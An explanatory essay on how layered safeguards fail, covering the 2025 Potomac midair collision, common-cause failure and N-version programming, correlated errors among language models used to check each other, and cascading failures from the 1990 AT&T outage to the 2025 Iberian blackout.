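On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's announcement *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

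The board's final report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), found no mechanical failure in either aircraft that contributed to the collision. The pilots and controllers were qualified and probably not tired. Yet nearly every safeguard between the two aircraft had some weakness before that evening:

| Safeguard | Weakness already present | On the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum altitude of 200 feet on the helicopter route | Left only about 75 feet below the path to runway 33, even at the river's edge | The aircraft collided at about 278 feet |
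| Separate controller for helicopters | No guidance on judging when the workload required one | One controller was handling up to 12 aircraft |
| Radio instructions | No warning when one transmission blocks another | The helicopter crew did not hear the instruction to pass behind the jet |
| Conflict alert in the control tower | Same signal for every conflict, and mostly false alarms | The controller asked whether the crew could see the jet, and they said yes |
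| Collision warning in the jet | No instruction to climb or descend below 900 feet during a descent | The pilots heard only "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before impact |
| The pilots' own eyes | Hard to pick out one aircraft against city lights | The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact |

The standard rules require airliners and helicopters near this airport to stay at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. But if a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft, the controller can make that pilot responsible for avoiding it, with no minimum distance. The NTSB calls this visual separation and found that it had become the main way controllers kept helicopters and airliners apart around the airport in good weather.

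Analysts working for the aviation authorities later counted the close encounters between airliners and helicopters at the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial flight operations. An airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically 15,214 times, and in 85 of these cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The counts come from radar, so they include encounters in which the pilots saw each other and kept apart as intended. A separate analysis found that in the 13 months before the accident, 260 of the 523 flights on the stretch of helicopter route where the collision happened, about half, went above the altitude limit at least once.

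Few of these encounters appeared in the records that people used. The army's near-miss database contained 24 reports covering more than five years, none of them from the Washington area. A safety officer in the helicopter unit told investigators that he had filed one report since taking the post, about a bird strike, and that the job had usually been "pretty easy". An automated system at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport over a three-year period that included the accident, but reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between airliners and helicopters there from February 2020 to October 2024.

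The NTSB concluded that long reliance on visual separation led to a drift in how controllers and helicopter crews worked, citing both Rasmussen and Vaughan. The pressures Rasmussen described were present. Airlines bunched their flights together, and incoming aircraft were closer than the agreed four miles about 40 per cent of the time, so controllers had to create gaps themselves, sometimes by sending arrivals to runway 33, as they did with the jet. Insisting on the standard distances would often have meant holding helicopters or telling airliners to abandon their landings, which would have caused delays and more work. In 2023 the regional radar facility asked for a lower arrival rate, but its manager said the request went no further because it was "too political".

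Success then made the practice look safe, as Vaughan would expect. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), told a congressional committee that, according to the report's analysis, visual separation had "repeatedly worked as expected", which made it harder for a busy controller to notice when it did not. Inspectors who visited the tower in November 2024 had heard a controller tell airliners a few times that a helicopter had them in sight before the helicopter's crew had reported seeing them.

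Snook's account, though, explains the last two minutes best. FAA rules require a crew to identify an aircraft before asking for visual separation, and the controller assumed that this crew had done so. An Army instructor told the NTSB that he sometimes answered before he had seen the traffic, if he knew it was far away. The NTSB thinks the instructor on the helicopter probably did the same, since he replied quickly when the jet was 6.5 nautical miles away, among several other sets of lights. Most of the Army pilots interviewed also thought that the route's altitude limits kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the routes to do that.

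The system at Washington had also become more tightly coupled. Much of the slack in air traffic control comes from the distance between aircraft, which, as Dulac and colleagues explain, gives a controller time to correct a mistake. Visual separation had removed much of that distance. When the alert sounded, the controller had about 20 seconds to respond.

### Whether drift is only visible in hindsight

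The case for drift depends heavily on studies of accidents. Vaughan, Snook and the NTSB all started with a disaster and worked backwards, and an organisation that relaxed its rules in the same way without an accident gets no inquiry. If investigators found drift behind 19 out of 20 accidents, but it was also present in 95 out of 100 organisations that had never had an accident, it would not distinguish the dangerous organisations from the rest. Perrow made the same complaint about investigators who blame bad management.

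If every complex system runs partly broken, as Cook argues, investigators will find broken parts after any accident, whether or not the system was in worse condition than others. He adds that people who know the outcome overestimate how obvious the warning signs were, and he thinks it naive to say that staff should have recognised them. Reason conceded that his comparison of latent failures with pathogens would be worthless if people could identify those failures only after a particular accident. The comparison needed general indicators of a system's health that predicted accidents across many kinds of system, and he did not claim to have them.

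The Washington case partly answers the objection, because some people identified this danger before the accident. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that stretch of the helicopter route and repeated the suggestion in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never told them why the FAA had not adopted the proposal. The FAA also refused to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, saying that the term "hotspot" applied to movements on the ground. Its own rules required an annual review of the chart, but it could not produce records of any.

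The evidence on whether the airport stood out gives the NTSB less support. From February 2020 to February 2025, cockpit collision-avoidance systems at the Washington airport instructed pilots to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. The airport ranked 114th of 257, so these figures would not have identified it as the most dangerous. However, they are a poor measure of this hazard, because the systems give no such instructions below 900 feet during descent. The jet was below that height when it collided with the helicopter.

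Most organisations that drift have no accident. If 100 plants had let each of their three safeguards slip to a 10 per cent failure rate, about one of them would have an accident each year, and the other 99 would look fine. Their clean records would not show whether drift is harmless or dangerous, and neither would a study of only the plant that failed. To find out, researchers would need to measure drift at many organisations beforehand, as Wolf measured the resources of oil refineries, and then compare what happened to them.

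The NTSB has recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of where they happen, which would make it possible to compare airports. Nobody can yet say whether 15,214 encounters in 39 months was unusual for a busy airport with helicopter routes. If that number were ordinary, drift would explain much less about the collision than the NTSB supposes.

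## Why backup safeguards fail together

The estimate of one accident in 100,000 years comes from multiplying the probabilities that each of the plant's three safeguards is out of action, which is 1 per cent for each. Multiplying them is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. Real safeguards are often not independent, even when engineers have worked to keep them separate.

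### What multiplication assumes

For two safeguards, A and B, the general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If the failures are independent, the last term is B's ordinary failure rate. Suppose each safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands (times the plant needs it). Then both fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 demands, or once in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables both, such as the loss of a power supply they share. Engineers call this common-cause failure, the failure of several parts for one shared reason. The pair can now fail in two ways:

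- The shared cause strikes: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands.
- Both happen to fail separately: 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081, or about once in 1.2 million demands.

Counting both shared and independent failures, the two safeguards fail together about once in 9,900 demands. That is a hundred times as often as multiplying their failure rates would suggest, even though nine-tenths of each safeguard's failures are still independent. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness hardly helps, because the shared cause still disables all three once in 10,000 demands. In the plant with three safeguards, if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, the accident rate rises from one in 100,000 years to one in 100 years.

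At Three Mile Island, closed valves on the two emergency lines cut off all three emergency pumps. If the test crew had forgotten to reopen the valves, that one mistake made all three pumps useless.

Design errors are harder to guard against than a shared crew or power supply. A duplicate pump protects against wear, but it has the same design faults as the original. Two copies of a program normally give the same wrong answer to the same input. So in the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system accepts the majority answer. The case for it rested on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

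### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

By the 1980s engineers were relying on the assumption that backups fail independently. Two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. One writer had suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists, since voting among the programs would correct their mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by the American computer scientists Knight and Leveson, tested the assumption.

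Researchers asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for the same task, which was to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out the same faults in every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

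Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. The gap was proportionally larger for three or more programs, which by the same rates should have failed together on fewer than one of the million inputs but did so on 704. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

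About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher does not explain the overlap. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that the angle between three points could be 180 degrees as well as zero when the points lay on a straight line.

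Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalize too far from this result. They had tested one small problem, the longest program was about 1,000 lines, and most of their programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. However, the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

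### Why separate work produces the same failures

Eckhardt and Lee developed a mathematical model of how programs written by people who never communicate can fail together. According to *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009), the model's main idea is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, whoever writes the program.

Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. The average of θ over all inputs is the ordinary failure rate, *p*. If two people write programs separately, the chance that both fail on that input is θ × θ, so their joint failure rate is the average of θ². By the definition of variance:

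P(both fail) = *p*² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two programs' failure rates gives only *p*² and leaves out the variance in difficulty between inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and any program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on each of these and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one in 1,000 inputs (0.01 × 0.1). Both fail together on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is a hundred times the rate that independence predicts.

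The result is almost the same as in the power supply example, even though these two programs share no parts. When one program fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, two students who sit an exam in separate rooms can both get the hardest question wrong without copying.

If the two teams use different methods, they may find different inputs hard. In this case, Littlewood and Rushby replace the variance with the covariance of the two difficulties, which measures how far inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. The covariance can be smaller than the variance, and even negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. A backup built on a different principle is therefore more likely to work when the first system fails than one that a different person wrote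 using the same method.

### Backups that do harm

Shared causes make a backup protect less than it seems to, and a backup can also add a new way to fail. The zirconium sheet that blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor in 1966 had been installed only because a safety committee insisted on it.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards around nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might produce less security. Extra safeguards add complexity, which creates new ways for one error to defeat several of them. People who know that others are also on watch may take less care, which he called social shirking. People who feel well protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

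An extra guard, for instance, is one more person who might help an attacker. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of ten has a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10 per cent chance. Cases outside security fit Sagan's other two reasons. Over the Potomac, the controller trusted that the helicopter crew had identified the jet. The backup O-ring in the space shuttle's booster joints made it easier to keep flying with damage to the main one.

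Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons. A simulation can show that a mechanism would work but not how often it operates at real plants. Matthew Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, described other harmful effects of adding guards, including damage to their morale, and cited interviews suggesting that these effects had occurred at some commercial plants. But Bunn pointed out, as Sagan acknowledged, that all these arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

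That holds for safeguards in general too, since nobody writes up the accidents that a backup quietly prevented.

### How much diversity still helps

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded from several experiments that using separately written versions of a program improves reliability over a single version, but by much less than if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Rushby point to Airbus's flight control systems, which use diverse software and had apparently been through a very large amount of flying without a critical failure. They concede that such evidence is available only after years of operation and does not show how much the diversity contributed.

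One proposal would let assessors multiply probabilities when one of two safeguards is simple enough that it might contain no design faults. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one uses about 100,000 lines of software, and its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. Whether the simple system contains a design fault does not depend on which emergency occurs, so an assessor can multiply the main system's failure rate by the chance that the simple one has a fault. With 99 per cent confidence that the simple system has none, the pair would fail at most once in 100,000 demands (0.001 × 0.01). Justifying the 99 per cent is difficult, and the calculation does not cover physical failures such as a broken wire.

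In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs through software tools. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million inputs. Of those 48, 27 never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

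Most of the overlap came from one misunderstanding of geometry. The task includes checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will hold them. Programs in different languages, from different companies' tools, made this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

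Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups never failed. They regard this as strong evidence for the method. However, one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of the single-program total. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting that program. Voting is still useful, since a buyer would not know in advance which program was bad. But it cannot remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once instead of 131 times.

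### Mistakes that language models share

The programs in that study came from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because these models produce text and code faster than people can review it, developers increasingly use one model to check another. How well this works depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from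 the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Random picking is a low bar, since people who write exam questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. To find out what the overlap costs, researchers have asked how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If *n* models have an average correlation of *r* between their errors (0 for no relation, 1 for identical errors), the standard formula is:

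independent votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. A shared cause similarly limits the benefit of adding more safeguards.

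All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Some of the sentences were ambiguous enough that the human readers disagreed, so a few of these errors may be defensible readings that the models shared.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested stronger models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs for which people had already settled the choice. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56.

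Three other studies used different tasks. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers questions about images, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough estimates of quantities, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts of 568 events.

| Study | Models | Correlation between errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
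| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from 3 companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 models that read images | 0.67 within a family, 0.53 across families | Fewer than 3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2, by the same formula |

The forecasting figure needs the most caution because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models in these panels answered separately, so the overlap did not come from them misleading one another.

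The models' shared errors may come partly from hard questions, as Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the sentence pairs by how much the human readers disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. With finer groups, the share rose to 13.5 per cent. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how well weaker models did, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed. So the leading models seem to share weaknesses that weaker models do not have, though Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause.

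### When one model checks another

When two model judges are each wrong 8 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, one judge's error coincides with an error by the other about 60 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, this would happen 8 per cent of the time. Both judges are wrong on about 5 items in 100, instead of fewer than 1. Adding the second judge therefore removes about 40 per cent of the first judge's errors, compared with 92 per cent if the two were independent. In terms of the power supply example, the shared part of the failures is closer to six-tenths than to one-tenth.

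These figures come from models judging the same answers, and the results may differ when one model checks another's work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, tested that more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One such review plus one by a model from another company found 56.7 per cent. The gain may reflect a better reviewer rather than diversity, because two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The study has one author, who could not verify some of the session records.

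Shared errors also distort scores when a company uses one model to mark another's answers, because the marker accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that markers overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially those from the same company.

Choosing models that differ more makes their votes more independent, but it doesn't always make the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, which doubled the panel's effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right on 91.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies on their own. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that for 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but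 a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring how much the judges' errors overlap on about 100 examples with trusted answers before relying on a panel. That is feasible for judges who err 8 times in 100. But a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 demands would fail an average of 0.1 times in 100 examples, and joint failures would be rarer still. Littlewood and Strigini had already found the same problem with conventional software. Directly measuring how often two highly reliable versions of a program fail together would take as long as measuring the whole system's reliability without knowing anything about its parts.

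## How a small failure becomes a sudden collapse

A shared cause can disable several parts of a system at once, but the failure of one part can also make others fail. In a cascade, each failure makes further failures more likely. A very small difference in how heavily the system was loaded beforehand can determine whether the damage stops at one part or spreads to the whole system.

### Ten lines that share a load

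Suppose ten power lines run side by side, each able to carry 100 units and carrying 90. One line trips, or disconnects automatically. Its load spreads over the other nine, which now carry 100 each and stay connected. If each line had been carrying 91, the other nine would have had to carry 101.1 each. They would have tripped too, and every customer would have lost power because the load was about 1 per cent higher.

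For *N* lines with capacity *C*, each carrying a load *L*, the total load is *N* × *L*. After one line trips, the other *N* − 1 must carry it between them:

*N* × *L* / (*N* − 1) ≤ *C*, so *L* ≤ *C*(*N* − 1) / *N*

If ten lines each have a capacity of 100 and share the load equally, each can carry at most 90 for the system to survive the loss of one line. The limit is 50 with two lines and 99 with 100 lines. For ten lines to survive the loss of two at once, each can carry at most 80.

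The nine overloaded lines would probably not trip at exactly the same moment. But when the next one tripped, the remaining eight would carry 113.75 units each, and after another, the remaining seven would carry 130. The overload grows with each trip, so the cascade can't stop by itself. An operator could stop it by cutting the total load from 910 units to 900 before the second line tripped, but a tightly coupled system doesn't allow time for that.

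Suppose a company starts with 80 units on each line and adds one unit to each every year. For ten years, any single line could trip without consequences, and engineers might reasonably cite any such trips as proof that the network copes. In the eleventh year, at 91 units, every line is still within its rating and every customer has power, but a single trip would black out everyone.

### How far one failure spreads

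Real parts differ in strength, so a failure may cause no others, or one, or several. Mathematicians describe this with a branching process, a model first used for the survival of family names. If each failure causes *r* others on average, the first causes *r*, those cause *r* × *r*, and so on. When *r* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

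As *r* increases, the average total number of failures rises slowly at first and then very fast. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 adds about 91. The table also shows the spread of outcomes, assuming that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent chance events.

| Failures caused by each failure (*r*) | Average total | Share of failures that cause no others | Share that grow to 100 or more |
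|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Fewer than 1 in a billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | About 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | About 7% |

Even when *r* is 0.99, more than a third of failures stay isolated, and a small minority of large cascades accounts for most of the average cascade size. Once *r* passes 1, a cascade can grow until it runs out of parts, but at 1.1 about 82 per cent of first failures still die out after limited damage. A system past the threshold could therefore absorb several faults in a row and look robust.

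In the ten-line network, *r* jumps from zero to nine as the load passes 90. In a large network with varied parts, *r* rises more gradually, as each part loses its spare capacity.

### The AT&T network, 15 January 1990

In 1990 AT&T carried most American long-distance calls through 114 large computerised switches. It designed each switch to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, an average of three minutes a year, and had met that target for years. On the afternoon of 15 January, the network began to fail. Over the next nine hours, about half of all attempted calls did not go through.

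According to a technical account AT&T published soon afterwards, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem at about 2:30 p.m. and, as designed, stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it reset. It sent the switches connected to it a request to hold their calls, and they marked it as out of service. When it was ready, it began sending out calls again, and each receiving switch treated the first of these calls as the signal to record it as back in service.

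A software update in mid-December had introduced a flaw into this last step. For several seconds after a switch received the first call from New York, two more call messages arriving from there within a hundredth of a second of each other could corrupt its data. If that happened, the processor handling them shut down to reset. A duplicate processor then took over, but it ran the same program, so another closely spaced pair could disable it as well. The switch dropped out of the signalling network, reset, and came back by sending calls to its neighbours, which exposed them to the same flaw.

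The flaw was a misplaced instruction in a C program. AT&T had tested the update in laboratories without encountering the timing that triggered the failure, and the switches had run it for a month. Traffic that day was lighter than on a normal Monday.

The failure had a shared cause and spread as a cascade. Every switch had the same flaw, so having 114 of them gave much less protection than one might expect. The flaw had no effect until a neighbouring switch recovered from a reset, and that recovery, a routine safeguard, spread the failure from switch to switch.

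Engineers first tried their standard procedures, which did not work. They then suspended signalling traffic on the backup links, so fewer messages reached the vulnerable processors. They cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m. The branching model plausibly explains why this worked. Heavier traffic made a damaging pair of messages more likely, so each reset led to more resets. With fewer messages, *r* fell below 1 and the cascade died out. The next day AT&T put the old program back.

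### Failures that outlast their trigger

The hardware problem in New York lasted seconds, but the network kept failing until late evening. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern "metastable failure" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Such a failure continues after its trigger has gone because the failed state produces the conditions that sustain it.

"Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems" gives the example of a database that can answer 300 queries a second. A website sends it 280 queries a second on behalf of users and repeats any query once if no answer comes in time. A ten-second network fault makes every query fail, so the website repeats them all. When the network returns, the database receives 560 queries a second and falls behind. Its answers arrive after the website has given up waiting, so the repeats continue, although users still want only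 280 answers a second.

Repairing the network does not help, since the network is no longer the problem. Operators have to cut users' queries below 150 a second, so that even twice that number is within the database's capacity. At loads between 150 and 300, the database can either work normally or stay collapsed, depending on what happened earlier. On an ordinary day, a load of 280 looks the same as a safe one, except that it makes better use of the machine.

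Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. They judged that at least four of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, were metastable. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures in their collection. They worked largely from reports that companies chose to publish, so the proportions may not hold for outages in general.

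Microsoft's outage of November 2026 had many of the same features. In Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the company traced it to a latent defect in the software of the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. Three conditions together exposed the defect:

- Planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity.
- Traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, had moved onto the same gateways.
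- North American demand was at its peak.

Microsoft considers the combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. In an earlier explanation, reported in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*, the executive Charles Lamanna named three factors, including the defect, and attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the previous day. The final report is more authoritative and lists four factors in all.

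The defect had been in place worldwide for more than three months. Load tests had missed it because they concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. Nearly 14 per cent of capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had about 16 per cent more work.

As servers stopped responding, the system sent their users to healthy servers, which Lamanna said is "normally what makes the service resilient". This time the extra users overloaded those servers in turn. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that when North American capacity ran out, traffic moved to other regions and spread the problem there. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of North American servers were unresponsive.

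When engineers restarted servers, the backlog of waiting requests immediately made them fail again. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). The defect remained throughout, so this was not a purely metastable failure, but the backlog helped keep the disruption going long after the North American peak had passed. Microsoft had faced the same danger after an outage in October 2025, when it restored its Azure content delivery service in phases to avoid overloading it again, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*.

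### Networks that need each other

Cascades can also spread between different kinds of systems. In September 2003, a blackout in Italy shut down computers that helped control the grid, and their loss caused more power stations to fail. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) used this event as the starting point for a mathematical model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*.

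One model has two networks with the same number of nodes, such as a network of power stations and a network of control computers. Each node works only if its partner in the other network works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. Removing some nodes at random from one network stops their partners from working. This cuts off other nodes, whose partners stop too, and so on until no more nodes fail.

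A single network with randomly placed links breaks up gradually as nodes are removed. If its nodes have four links each on average, the main cluster shrinks steadily and disappears when 75 per cent of the nodes have been removed. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse abruptly when only about 39 per cent have been removed. Just before that point, about 31 per cent of the original nodes are still working together, and just after it almost none are. In general, a single random network stays connected only if more than a fraction 1/*k* of its nodes remain, where *k* is the average number of links per node, while the dependent pair needs about 2.46/*k*.

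This result depends on every node relying completely on its partner. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) found that if enough nodes can work without a partner, the collapse becomes gradual again. A control centre with its own generator is one example of such a node.

Connections between networks can also help. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2012) modelled two networks that pass excess load to each other. A few links made large cascades less likely, because each network could absorb some of the other's overflow. Too many links made them more likely again, because cascades spread from one network to the other. So Buldyrev's model doesn't show that isolated systems are always safer.

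### Designs that suit the expected shock

Redirecting traffic protected Microsoft's email on the many days when a few servers failed, but it spread the trouble when a defect affected them all. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle argued that this kind of contrast is typical of carefully designed systems, which are efficient and robust against the disturbances their designers planned for but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. They call this combination "robust, yet fragile".

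One model is a forest that a manager protects with firebreaks. In a simplified version, 100 trees stand in a row, and a spark burns every tree up to the nearest firebreak on each side. The manager has four firebreaks and knows that 99 sparks in 100 land among the first 20 trees. The manager can divide the row into five equal blocks of 20, or put a firebreak after every fifth tree in the first 20 and leave the other 80 as one block.

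| Average number of trees lost per fire | Evenly spaced firebreaks | Firebreaks where sparks usually land |
|---|---|---|
| Sparks land where the manager expects | 20 | 5.75 |
| Sparks become equally likely everywhere | 20 | 65 |

The second design is clearly better as long as the manager's information is right. It would also have the better record, since 99 fires in 100 would burn only five trees, but the manager could learn nothing from that record about sparks elsewhere. Carlson and Doyle showed that designs of this kind can produce many small losses and a few enormous ones, which makes the average loss hard to estimate from past fires.

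People can easily say after any accident that the designers had protected the system against something else. That explanation is more informative when a trade-off forced the weakness. The manager with four firebreaks cannot protect both parts of the row well. With 19, a manager could avoid this weakness by putting one after every fifth tree, but clearing that much land would cost more.

### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

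Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:33 on a mild, sunny Monday. *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), a report by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, calls it the most significant power system event in Europe in over two decades. The blackout cut off all electricity demand in both countries, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

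The problem in the Spanish blackout was too much voltage. Operators control voltage partly through reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and power plants can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output dropped, they absorbed less, regardless of the voltage.

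Twice in the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines to calm it. This worked, but it also pushed up the voltage. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a trade magazine's summary of the investigators' 472-page final report, gives the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
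| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output, and small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | About 500 MW and 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips because of high voltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose their solar plants | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in several regions | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe's grid | |
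| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |

As with the ten lines, disconnecting protected each plant but made conditions worse for the rest. A disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at neighbouring plants and tripped more of them. The successive losses after the first minute grew from 355 MW to 727 MW and then 928 MW.

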